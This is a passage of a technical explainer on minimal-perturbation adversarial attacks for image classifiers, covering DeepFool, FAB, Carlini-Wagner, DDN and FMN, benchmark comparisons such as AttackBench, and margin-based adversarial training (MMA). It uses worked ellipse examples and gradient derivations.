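When $\tilde x$ is on the boundary, the projection gives the point nearest to $x_0$ on the flat surface that touches the boundary at $\tilde x$. If the prediction at that point is still correct, SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool again from there and repeats the projection. When $\tilde x$ is the boundary point nearest to $x_0$, the perturbation already lies along the gradient, so the projection doesn't change it.

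In the ellipse example, the projection takes $(1.569,\,0.620)$ to about $(1.253,\,0.820)$. That point is 1.397 from the start, closer than any point of the ellipse, and the classifier still classifies it correctly. DeepFool's steps then return it to the boundary at $(1.240,\,0.785)$, which is 1.434 from the start. The next two rounds reach distances of 1.425 and 1.422, approaching 1.419. The search alternates between the two sides of the nearest point, moving closer to it each time. Because the touching line always lies outside the ellipse, the projected point never changes the prediction, so in a case like this an iteration limit has to end the search.

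Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that repeating the projection alone leads either to a perturbation aligned with the gradient or to no perturbation at all. The projection doesn't ensure that the altered input reaches the boundary, so they combine it with DeepFool's steps, which move the input there. They tried several ways of alternating the two and got the shortest perturbations by running DeepFool until the input was misclassified before each single projection. They suggest that several projections in a row may undo the progress towards the boundary. The main method is for $L_2$, with simple extensions to $L_\infty$ and to a chosen wrong class.

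When there are several classes, $w$ is the gradient of the new label's score minus the gradient of the original label's score. The projection therefore uses the boundary that DeepFool reached, even if the boundary with another class is closer.

FAB, the boundary attack that Croce and Hein later included in AutoAttack, corrects the direction more gradually. At the current point $x_k$ it estimates a flat boundary from the gradient, as DeepFool does. Let $P_k(z)$ be the valid image on that estimated boundary nearest to $z$. Leaving out a small overshoot, FAB's step is

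$$x_{k+1}=(1-\alpha)\,P_k(x_k)+\alpha\,P_k(x_0).$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is a DeepFool step with pixel limits. A positive $\alpha$ moves the new point along the estimated boundary towards the part nearest the original image. When the new point is misclassified, FAB records it if it is the closest to the original so far, and then moves it part of the way back towards the original.

From $(1.569,\,0.620)$ in the ellipse example, a step with $\alpha=0.1$ gives $(1.538,\,0.640)$. The distance falls from 1.446 to 1.436 and the point stays almost on the boundary, whereas SuperDeepFool's full projection moved the point clearly off the boundary, so it had to be brought back. FAB handles $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Each step solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest point that lies on the estimated boundary and within the pixel limits, which Pintor and colleagues consider relatively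 compute-intensive.

### Charging for a correct prediction: Carlini–Wagner and ALMA

The methods so far head for the boundary and then correct the length. A penalty method combines both aims in one quantity and minimises it by gradient descent. The $L_2$ attack from Carlini and Wagner minimises, in its untargeted form,

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\max\big(m(x+\delta),\,0\big).$$

The second term is positive as long as the classifier is right and falls to zero at the decision boundary. The constant $c$ sets its weight. If $c$ is too small, a short perturbation that doesn't change the prediction minimizes the objective.

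In the ellipse example with $c=1$, the minimum is at $(1.6,\,1.0)$, which the classifier still gets right. The minimum first reaches the boundary when $c$ is about 1.77, exactly at the nearest point. The exact minimum stays there for any larger $c$, so in principle setting $c$ too high does no harm.

The size of $c$ matters in practice because gradient descent approaches the minimum in steps. With a large $c$, the early steps follow whatever direction lowers the margin fastest and almost ignore the perturbation's length. Because the problem is non-convex, they can end up near a part of the boundary that isn't the closest to the original image. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest $c$ that gives a misclassified image, using a modified binary search with a full run of gradient descent at each value. In 70% of cases on MNIST, the perturbation from the smallest working $c$ was within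 5% of the best they found at any $c$.

No single constant would work for all images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, recorded the best constants this attack found on MNIST. They ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000, and were often higher for adversarially trained models.

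Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalty functions and found that the cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had used, performed worst. A trained network is usually so confident about a clean image that the gradient of the cross-entropy is tiny. The gradient's average size was about $2^{-20}$ at the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. Differences between raw scores change much more evenly during the search.

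To keep pixels valid, the attack writes each altered pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_i$, and searches over $w_i$. Clipping would also produce valid pixels, but it can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. After the search, Carlini and Wagner round the pixels to whole brightness levels and, if rounding spoils the result, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

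Carlini and Wagner's $L_\infty$ version needs a different length term, because the $L_\infty$ norm depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has moved by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the gradient of the norm acts only on the first. The next step may shrink the first and let the second grow, and the search oscillates between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize the part of every change that exceeds a threshold $\tau$, so that all the large changes shrink together. When every change is below $\tau$, they multiply $\tau$ by 0.9 and continue the search.

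The $L_0$ version runs the $L_2$ attack repeatedly. After each run, it finds the pixel whose change contributed least to lowering the margin, resets it to its original value, and keeps it fixed in later runs. The search stops when the attack can no longer succeed by changing only the remaining pixels.

The repeated runs with different constants are what make this attack slow. Augmented Lagrangian methods, a standard tool for constrained optimisation, adjust the price while the search is under way. In their textbook form they keep a price $\mu\ge0$ and a positive constant $\rho$, and alternate between improving $\delta$ and updating

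$$\mu\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\mu+\rho\,m(x+\delta)\big).$$

While the classifier still labels the perturbed example correctly, $m$ is positive and its multiplier rises. Once the perturbation crosses the decision boundary, $m$ is negative and the multiplier falls, which lets the perturbation shrink. Each gradient step for $\delta$ weights $\nabla m$ by the updated multiplier. In the ellipse example, the multiplier would settle at about 1.77, the value that the Carlini–Wagner attack has to find by trial.

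ALMA applies this approach to minimal perturbations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe it as a framework for several distance measures, including $L_2$. The user must still set the number of steps in advance, and if it is too small, the Lagrange multiplier and the perturbation may not have converged.

### Adjusting the radius at every step: DDN and FMN

Bisection changes the radius only after a complete PGD run, whereas the DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) attack changes it after every gradient step. Rony and colleagues, who developed DDN, point out that the fixed-radius problem is easier than the smallest-perturbation problem because a simple projection can enforce a limit on length but not a wrong prediction. DDN therefore always works at a set length, which it adjusts according to whether the last attempt changed the prediction.

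DDN starts with no perturbation and a length of $\varepsilon=1$. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image, rescale it to a fixed step length $\alpha$, and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the current image is misclassified, multiply $\varepsilon$ by $1-\gamma$. If not, multiply it by $1+\gamma$.
3. Rescale the new perturbation to have length exactly $\varepsilon$, and clip the pixels to the valid range.

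At the end, DDN returns the shortest successful perturbation it found. It needs no weight on the perturbation's length, because the length isn't part of the loss. The cross-entropy's tiny gradients near a clean image also aren't a problem, because DDN rescales the gradient and so uses only its direction.

Suppose DDN has reached the point where DeepFool stopped in the ellipse example, $(1.569,\,0.620)$, with $\varepsilon=1.446$, and that this counts as a success. For simplicity, assume the gradient step points in the direction that reduces the margin. With $\alpha=0.5$, adding the step turns the perturbation towards the perpendicular. With $\gamma=0.01$, the length falls to about 1.43. The rescaled perturbation leads to $(1.483,\,0.665)$, which is slightly inside the ellipse, so the shorter perturbation still succeeds because its direction has changed.

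When the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, a gradient step no longer changes its direction. Only its length changes, which moves the perturbed example back and forth across the boundary. A decrease followed by an increase multiplies the length by $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma)=1-\gamma^2$, which is 0.9975 for $\gamma=0.05$. The search therefore tests differences in length finer than 5%, even with a fixed $\gamma$.

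DDN works only with $L_2$. Pintor and colleagues designed Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) to extend the idea to $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. DDN always rescales the perturbation to a norm of exactly $\varepsilon$, whereas FMN treats $\varepsilon$ as an upper limit. Rescaling restricts where the search can go, which is a particular problem for norms that favour changing few pixels.

FMN has no arbitrary starting radius. Until its first success, it uses the gradient to estimate how far away the boundary is and sets

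$$\varepsilon_k=\|\delta_{k-1}\|_p+\frac{m(x+\delta_{k-1})}{\|\nabla m(x+\delta_{k-1})\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The estimate divides by the gradient's $L_q$ norm because a perturbation of $L_p$ length $s$ can lower a linear margin by at most $s$ times that norm. Here $q$ is 2 for $L_2$ and 1 for $L_\infty$. At $(2,2)$ in the ellipse example, the first estimate is $4/5=0.8$ in $L_\infty$ and $4/\sqrt{17}\approx0.970$ in $L_2$, which is the length of DeepFool's first step.

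After the first success, FMN adjusts the limit $\varepsilon$ much as DDN does. If the image is misclassified, FMN reduces $\varepsilon$ by a fraction $\gamma_k$, or to the length of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller. It increases $\varepsilon$ by the same fraction if the image is classified correctly. $\gamma_k$ shrinks as the search goes on, which damps the swings across the boundary.

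Between these adjustments, FMN takes a gradient step to lower the margin, then projects the perturbation back inside the limit and clips the pixels. In $L_\infty$ the projection caps each change at $\varepsilon$. In $L_0$ it keeps the $\varepsilon$ largest changes and sets the others to zero.

A user can also start FMN from an image of another class. FMN then runs a ten-step binary search along the line between the two images to find where the prediction changes, and starts from there. If the classifier labels the two images differently, this guarantees that FMN finds an adversarial example early, although that example may be far from the nearest point on the decision boundary.

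In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) built a version of FMN with interchangeable losses, optimisers and step-size schedules. They left out the linear estimate of the boundary distance and started the search with no limit on the perturbation. In preliminary experiments, they found that the estimate saved queries early in the search but made little difference to the final perturbation.

### Choosing which wrong class to aim for

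An untargeted search looks for a perturbation that causes any wrong prediction, while a targeted search looks for one that causes a chosen class $t$, usually by reducing the gap between the highest other score and the score of $t$. If the searches were exact, the shortest untargeted perturbation would be the shortest of the targeted ones across all wrong classes, so searching for each class separately would gain nothing.

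Approximate searches often miss a smaller perturbation that would also change the prediction. An untargeted search on the margin follows whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, and that class's boundary may not be the nearest. Suppose the correct class leads class A by 1 and class B by 3. If the lead over A falls by 0.5 per unit of $L_2$ distance and the lead over B falls by 6, then A's boundary is 2 away and B's is only 0.5 away. An untargeted search that starts towards A can end at A's boundary without ever coming near B's.

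*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves that for a linear model the nearest class is the one with the smallest ratio of score gap to gradient difference. DeepFool recalculates this ratio at every step. MALT calculates it once, at the clean image, for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, and then runs a fixed-radius targeted attack on the nine with the smallest ratios. AutoAttack picks its nine targets by score alone. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 on ImageNet. Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed and MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores.

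The ratio is only as accurate as the linear approximation at the clean image. It is more reliable to search towards every wrong class and keep the smallest perturbation found. Carlini and Wagner did this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they sampled 100 target classes at random. They regard an untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate substitute for searching towards every class.

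The target class only guides the search, so a targeted run can also succeed by reaching a different wrong class. If a run aimed at "deer" produces an image that the model classifies as "horse", the prediction is still wrong, and Scionis and colleagues count the perturbation as a valid solution to the untargeted problem. Every success gives an upper bound on the same minimum distance, so an extra run towards another class can shorten the recorded perturbation but never lengthen it.

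## How close do the searches come to the minimum, and at what cost?

Every search returns only an upper bound on the input margin, because a shorter perturbation may exist. The minimum was known in the ellipse example but isn't for a neural network, so researchers have to judge a search's error in other ways.

### Bounding the margin from both sides

A lower bound on the input margin is a length below which no perturbation can change the prediction. For the ellipse with the start at $(2,2)$, the output margin $a^2/4+b^2-1$ is convex, so it never falls below its linear approximation at $(2,2)$. That approximation is positive at every point within 0.970 of the start, so the input margin is at least 0.970. DeepFool's result gives an upper bound of about 1.446, and the true value is 1.419.

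A network's output margin is not convex, so a certified lower bound takes more work. One common method starts with the range of values each pixel can have inside a ball and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible score. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, the network classifies every point in the ball correctly. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the certified radius is smaller than the true margin.

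Exact verification removes this slack by checking cases. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the network is linear once each unit's state is fixed. Twenty undecided units allow about a million combinations, and each additional unit doubles that number. Verifiers can skip many of these cases, but exact answers are still mostly limited to small networks. Mura and colleagues consider exhaustive or formal verification infeasible in practice for evaluations like theirs.

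For larger networks, researchers usually compare a search's result with the shortest perturbation that any of many attacks finds. That length is only an upper bound on the minimum, so the comparison can reveal a poor search but can't confirm that a search reached the minimum. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together.

In their own experiments, the attacks gave very different results on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness. The median $L_1$ perturbation was 109.4 with FAB, 5.44 with the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary, and 1.96 with FMN. Using FAB alone would have overestimated the median margin by a factor of at least 55.

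### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared about twenty attacks, in 102 implementations, under the same budget. The tests covered five CIFAR-10 networks, using all 10,000 test images, and four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images. One network for each dataset was undefended.

The benchmark allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image. An ordinary step uses one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so the limit allowed 1,000 steps. The benchmark recorded the shortest successful perturbation found along the way, because some implementations return their last perturbation even when an earlier one was better. Fixed-radius attacks such as PGD had to search for a radius by doubling or halving it and then bisecting. This search split the 1,000 steps among ten runs of about 100 steps each.

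The benchmark scores an attack against the best result of all the attacks together. Let $d_i$ be the length the attack finds for image $i$, let $d_i^*$ be the shortest length any attack finds, and let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest of the $d_i^*$. Cinà and colleagues define the score, called optimality, through areas under curves of robust accuracy. Written with individual lengths, it is

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\sum_i\max(\varepsilon_0-d_i,\,0)}{\sum_i(\varepsilon_0-d_i^*)},$$

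where the sums cover the images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%.

The score can understate the percentage error in length. If the best lengths for three images are 2, 4 and 10, and an attack's perturbations are all 10% too long, its score is $(7.8+5.6+0)/(8+6+0)$, or 95.7%. If the hardest image needed 30 instead of 10, the same 10% error would give a score of 98.9%. Small differences in optimality therefore matter more than they appear to, especially when a few images have very large margins.

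These attacks had the highest average optimality on CIFAR-10:

| Norm | Highest | Next |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| $L_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% |
| $L_2$ | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| $L_\infty$ | APGD with several target classes, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% |

σ-zero is a search built for $L_0$. PDPGD adjusts the weight on misclassification during the search, much as ALMA does. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that chooses its own step sizes. On ImageNet, σ-zero and DDN again came first in $L_0$ and $L_2$, and versions of APGD came first in $L_1$ and $L_\infty$.

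In $L_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, APGD beat every attack designed to find minimal perturbations. This is surprising because APGD is a fixed-radius attack that has to be repeated at ten radii, and much of the work is discarded. In $L_2$ it was slower than DDN, taking 709 seconds compared with 278, even though it used fewer passes (about 1,530 compared with 1,996).

The DeepFool implementation in Foolbox, a library of attacks, reached an $L_2$ optimality of only 40.6%, using about 510 passes and 21 seconds. A larger budget would not have helped, because DeepFool stops soon after it reaches the boundary.

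Nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient, so its raw size does not determine the step length. None of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size. The winners share these features, but Cinà and colleagues did not test the effect of each by removing them one at a time.

### Implementations and settings

The same attack can give very different results in different software. The original code for APGD scored 90.9% in $L_1$ on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, an attack library, scored about 26%. ART's version starts each run from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its budget before it could try smaller radii.

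On ImageNet, the original code was weaker than the version in the AdvLib library, scoring 39.1% in $L_\infty$ against 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's version used the ratio of two score differences. Some implementations of FAB and of the Carlini–Wagner attack compute two gradients separately where one would do, so each step needs an extra backward pass. A published comparison between two attacks may therefore partly reflect differences in their code.

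Mura and colleagues measured how much better FMN becomes with careful tuning. Their method, HO-FMN, tries three losses, three optimisers and different step-size schedules, in twelve combinations. For each combination, it runs 32 trials of 200 steps on a batch of 128 images to find the settings that give the smallest median $L_\infty$ perturbation. A statistical model of the earlier results picks most of the settings to try. The most reliable combination was plain gradient descent with a smoothly shrinking step and the ratio loss from AdvLib's APGD. It was among the best three on all nine CIFAR-10 models and came first on six.

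On 1,000 separate test images per model, the best tuned version lowered measured robust accuracy at 8/255 by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points compared with standard FMN. On one model, it fell from 63.5% to 59.6%. On three ImageNet models at 4/255, the reduction was 1.9 to 2.6 points. The models were unchanged, so standard FMN had overstated their robustness by at least these amounts.

The comparison with APGD is closer. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN beat APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but they compared the best of three tuned versions of HO-FMN, chosen on the test images, with the better of two versions of APGD. The HO-FMN version that ranked first in tuning beat APGD on four models, tied on one and lost on four.

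Tuning one combination took 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single 200-step attack on the same batch. The tuning used 12,800 passes per image in the batch, or about 154,000 per image for all twelve combinations. This much computation is acceptable for a finished model, because the chosen settings can then be reused for any number of test images.

Once tuned, FMN was faster than bisection with APGD. It took about 5 seconds on a batch of 128 images and found a median perturbation of 0.053. Four runs of APGD took 15 to 16 seconds and reached 0.054, and a fifth brought no improvement. The difference of 0.001 is too small to rank the attacks, since five bisections starting from the range 0 to 32/255 leave an uncertainty of 1/255, or about 0.004.

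### Robust accuracy at every radius

A minimal-perturbation search gives more than a median. Suppose it finds lengths of 3, 6, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255, for four images, and the model already misclassifies a fifth image. Robust accuracy is at most 60% at a radius of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255. In general, if $d_i$ is the length found for image $i$ and is zero for images already misclassified, the estimate at any radius is

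$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i:\ d_i>\varepsilon\}.$$

One set of searches therefore gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius, while a fixed-radius attack gives one point per run. Further searching can only shorten the distances $d_i$, so any improvement lowers the estimated curve towards the true one.

Scionis and colleagues used this to build an alternative to AutoAttack. They combined several searches and kept the shortest perturbation for each image. Their pool had seven kinds of search, including FMN, DDN and ALMA, with extra runs from random starting points or towards particular wrong classes. They also added a new version of APGD that adjusts its radius within a single run, as FMN does, so it needs no bisection.

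Running the whole pool on every image would take too much computation. Scionis and colleagues therefore built the ensemble with a greedy procedure, which at each step added or extended the run that raised average optimality most per extra pass. They stopped it at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. They chose the runs using 17 models and tested the result on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model. Average optimality on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the choice of attacks was not specific to the models used to make it.

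The 4,000-pass $L_\infty$ ensemble spends 800 passes on FMN and the rest on the new APGD with two losses. The $L_2$ ensembles leave out DDN, although AttackBench ranked it first in that norm. An ensemble gains from an attack only where the others do worse, so a strong attack can add little. Some attacks also stop being useful early. FMN's main run in the $L_1$ ensemble gets only 100 passes, or 50 steps, even when the total is 12,000.

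The table gives the results on the 13 test models. The last two columns compare the 12,000-pass ensemble with AutoAttack at the standard radius for each norm and dataset.

| Norm | Mean optimality, 4,000 passes | Mean optimality, 12,000 passes | Models where the ensemble was at least as strong | Mean robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 97.83% | 98.94% | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
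| $L_2$ | 98.83% | 99.56% | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $L_\infty$ | 99.29% | 99.57% | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

In $L_2$, the ensemble was clearly stronger than AutoAttack, meaning that it reduced robust accuracy further. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 15.5% under the ensemble and 20.3% under AutoAttack. In $L_\infty$, the norm used for most robustness figures in adversarial training, AutoAttack was slightly stronger. The ensemble matched it on four models, did better on one and did worse on eight, by at most 0.9 percentage points.

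Scionis and colleagues also compared the whole curves, and the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models in $L_\infty$. This evidence is weaker because they ran AutoAttack at about ten radii per model and drew straight lines between the results, so its curve is partly an estimate. The best-known lengths used to compute the optimality score also came from the pool that supplied the ensemble and did not include AutoAttack's results.

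Which method needs less computation depends on how many radii matter. AutoAttack stops working on an image once an attack succeeds, so it needs more passes on robust models. For the 13 models in $L_\infty$, it used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image at the standard radius. The highest count was for a CIFAR-10 model, on which the ensemble measured the same robust accuracy of 67.8% with 4,000 passes. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy with fewer passes, 32.2% with 3,244, while the ensemble measured 33.7% with 4,000 and 33.1% with 12,000.

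The ensemble takes far fewer passes than AutoAttack to compute a full curve. At a radius where about half the images survive, AutoAttack needs roughly 5,000 passes per image, so ten such radii would take about 50,000. The ensemble covers every radius with at most 12,000.

The curves can also change which model looks better. At an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model trained against $L_\infty$ attacks had 70.3% robust accuracy, while another trained against three norms together had 58.9%. At larger radii the order reversed, and the second model had a slightly larger area under its curve. That area equals the average length of the perturbations found, so the searches' estimate of the average margin was larger for the second model. Such crossings seem rarer in $L_\infty$, where Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose order reversed beyond the standard radius.

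Scionis and colleagues suggest that a shorter test can save time when comparing models. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, they reject the new model, because further attacks can only lower its curve. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it further. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, which can miss a great deal on models whose gradients are misleading. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not evaluate such models faithfully.

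### Searches of 10 to 20 steps

A search inside the training loop has to run again whenever the weights have changed, so it can afford perhaps 10 or 20 steps. That is 20 to 40 passes per image instead of 2,000. The best evidence on what such a short search loses comes from Pintor and colleagues. They recorded how many forward passes each attack needed before its median perturbation was within 10% of its value after 1,000. For FMN and DDN, one forward pass corresponds to one step. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the untargeted attacks needed:

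| Attack | Norm | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | $L_2$ | 13 | 20 | 4 |
| FMN | $L_2$ | 28 | 23 | 7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | $L_2$ | 67 | 39 | 33 |
| FMN | $L_\infty$ | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| FMN | $L_1$ | 48 | 85 | 31 |

About 20 steps bring DDN and FMN close to the median perturbation sizes they reach after 1,000 steps in $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. The remaining 980 steps shorten the median perturbation by only about a tenth. A 10% overestimate would make a margin of 8/255 look like roughly 9/255.

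A search during training will probably do worse than this. For each image, Pintor and colleagues ran FMN with twelve combinations of settings and starting points and kept the best result at every stage, so a result reported at 20 steps took 240 steps per image. When they used the same settings for all images, FMN's median $L_2$ perturbation on the first model after 1,000 passes rose from 0.61 to 0.67, also about 10%. If the two errors compound, a single 20-step run would overestimate the median margin by about 20%. The error on individual images could be larger.

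The figures also come from long runs that reached a good result early. FMN gradually reduces its step size over the planned length of the run, so after 20 of 1,000 steps the step size has hardly shrunk. A run planned for 20 steps reduces it much sooner, which could make the result better or worse.

Short searches are less reliable on some other models. On the MNIST network trained for provable robustness, DDN needed 474 steps in $L_2$ to come within 10% of its final value, and FMN needed 190.

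The starting length also matters. DDN starts at length 1 and, with $\gamma=0.05$, can't get much below 0.4 in 20 steps, apart from the effect of clipping pixels. That is short enough for most images on the three CIFAR-10 models, where the median was between 0.6 and 0.9. An image with a true margin of 0.1, which can easily occur early in training, would need nearly 50 steps. FMN avoids this slow approach by first estimating the distance to the boundary. The estimate saves passes only early in a search, but searches during training are short enough to end in that early phase.

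## How does training at the smallest successful perturbation work?

Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, from Ding and colleagues, runs a short search for the smallest successful perturbation of every correctly classified image in each training batch. The length it finds becomes that image's training radius, which is 3/255 for an image 3/255 from the decision boundary and 15/255 for one 15/255 away. If training moves the boundary farther from an image, that image's radius grows.

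The objective contains the input margins themselves:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\big(0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\big)\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}J_\theta(x_j,y_j).$$

Here $d_\theta$ is the input margin, $J_\theta$ is an ordinary classification loss on the clean image, and $\beta$ balances the two sums. With a threshold $d_{\max}$ of 12/255, an image with a margin of 5/255 contributes 7/255, and an image with a margin of 12/255 or more contributes nothing. Without the threshold, training could keep lowering the total by extending margins that are already large. For a misclassified image, small changes to the weights usually leave the margin at zero, so the second sum first trains the network to classify the image correctly.

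Apart from the threshold, this objective maximises the average margin, so a larger margin on one image can make up for a smaller margin on another. A hard-margin support vector machine, a classical linear classifier, instead maximises the smallest margin in the training set.

### The gradient of the margin

Gradient descent on this objective needs the derivative of the margin with respect to the weights $\theta$, and the margin is the result of a minimisation. In fixed-radius training the ball stays the same while the weights change, so Danskin's theorem gives the gradient. In MMA the weights determine which perturbations succeed, so the set being searched changes with them and Danskin's theorem cannot be applied directly.

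Let $L(\delta,\theta)$ be the strongest wrong class's score minus the correct class's score at $x+\delta$. This is the output margin with its sign reversed, so it is negative while the classifier is right and zero on the boundary. As the weights change, the smallest successful perturbation $\delta^*(\theta)$ changes too, but it always ends on the boundary:

$$L(\delta^*(\theta),\theta)=0.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

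$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}=0.$$

At the nearest boundary point, the gradient of the length must also line up with the gradient of $L$. For some number $\lambda$,

$$\frac{\partial\|\delta^*\|}{\partial\delta}=-\lambda\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}.$$

The margin is $\|\delta^*(\theta)\|$, so the chain rule and these two equations give

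$$\nabla_\theta d=\Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial\|\delta^*\|}{\partial\delta}=-\lambda\Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}=\lambda\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}.$$

The term for how $\delta^*$ moves has dropped out. In $L_2$ the gradient of the length is a unit vector pointing in the direction in which $L$ rises, so $\lambda=-1/\|\nabla_\delta L\|_2$ and

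$$\nabla_\theta d=-\frac{1}{\|\nabla_\delta L(\delta^*,\theta)\|_2}\,\nabla_\theta L(\delta^*,\theta).$$

Training can therefore increase the margin by holding the altered image $x+\delta^*$ fixed and lowering the loss there, as in ordinary adversarial training. Ding and colleagues print the scalar without its minus sign, but both the alignment condition in their proof and their advice to lower the loss require it.

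To check this on the ellipse used earlier, let the boundary be $a^2/4+b^2=\theta$, with $\theta=1$ initially and the correct region outside. The nearest boundary point to $(2,2)$ is 1.419 away, and the gradient of $L$ there has length 1.6. Since $L=\theta-a^2/4-b^2$, its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is 1, so the derivative of the margin is $-1/1.6=-0.625$. Lowering $\theta$ to 0.9 should therefore increase the margin by about 0.0625. The actual distance to the smaller ellipse is 1.483, an increase of 0.064.

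The formula holds if the smallest successful perturbation is unique, the norm and $L$ have continuous second derivatives near it, and a matrix built from those derivatives and the gradient of $L$ is invertible. The matrix is not invertible if the gradient of $L$ vanishes at $\delta^*$, or if the boundary curves around the image exactly as the ball does. Uniqueness can fail in simple cases. If the image is at the centre of the ellipse and the correct region is inside, the top and bottom of the boundary are both 1 away, so moving only the top outwards leaves the margin at 1.

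Most image classifiers are ReLU networks, whose units replace negative inputs with zero. Neither these networks nor the $L_\infty$ norm is smooth. A weaker result holds for ReLU networks with a unique $\delta^*$: some change of the weights lowers the loss $L$ at $\delta^*$, and a small enough step in that direction increases the margin. This works because the highest value of $L$ in a ball whose radius equals the margin is zero. If an update brings that value below zero, no perturbation within the old margin succeeds, so the new margin must be larger. Too large a step could lower $L$ at $\delta^*$ while raising it above zero elsewhere in the ball. The result also assumes that the weights are not at a local minimum of the loss, and it gives no formula for how fast the margin grows.

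In practice MMA descends the loss at $\delta^*$ and leaves out the scalar. For a single image this changes only the step size, but in a batch it changes how much each image counts. Suppose $L$ rises by 10 per unit of distance near one image's boundary and by 1 near another's. Lowering $L$ by 0.1 adds about 0.01 to the first margin and 0.1 to the second, so the true gradient of the average margin gives the second image's loss gradient ten times the weight, whereas MMA weights them equally. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which presents a later margin-based method called DyART, criticizes MMA for treating the scalar as a constant and so not properly following the margin's gradient.

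### What fixed-radius training does to the margin

Ding and colleagues also worked out when ordinary adversarial training enlarges margins. Suppose an update at a fixed radius $\varepsilon$ lowers the highest value of $L$ in the ball, which was $\rho$ before the update. The distance an attacker must go to bring $L$ up to $\rho$ then cannot have become shorter. What this means for the margin depends on the radius:

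- If $\varepsilon$ equals the margin, $\rho$ is zero, so this distance is the margin itself and the update increases it.
- If $\varepsilon$ is below the margin, $\rho$ is at most zero, so an attacker reaches it no later than the boundary. Training maximises a lower bound on the margin.
- If $\varepsilon$ is above the margin, $\rho$ is at least zero, so an attacker reaches it no sooner than the boundary. Training maximises an upper bound on the margin.

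Raising an upper bound on the margin can leave the margin itself unchanged or even reduce it. Suppose that along one direction the loss at distance $\delta$ is $L=\delta-3$, with distances in units of 1/255. The margin is then 3, and the highest loss within a radius of 8 is 5. Suppose that after an update $L=2\delta-4$ up to $\delta=4$ and stays at 4 beyond that. The update has lowered the highest loss in the ball from 5 to 4, which is the goal of training, but it has also reduced the margin from 3 to 2.

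The lower bound is also a limited guarantee. In the same example, the highest loss at a radius of 2 is $-1$. An update that lowers this loss keeps every perturbation up to 2 harmless, so the margin stays above 2 but could still drop from 3 to 2.5.

The theorem uses the difference between raw scores as its loss. For cross-entropy, which training normally uses, the argument is approximate and covers only the lower-bound case. It also assumes that the update lowers the true maximum loss in the ball, which PGD can only estimate.

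Nearly all margins are close to zero when training begins, so any useful fixed radius is initially too large for most images. Ding and colleagues therefore predicted that raising the radius gradually would help when the final radius is large. However, the theorem can't be used to predict which radii are too large. A margin smaller than $\varepsilon$ may shrink but need not, and training at 8/255 works well even though that radius initially exceeds almost every margin.

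### AN-PGD and the stored radius

MMA needs an estimate of $\delta^*$ for every correctly classified image at every step. The search, AN-PGD (Adaptive Norm PGD), runs PGD only once and then adjusts the length of the perturbation it found:

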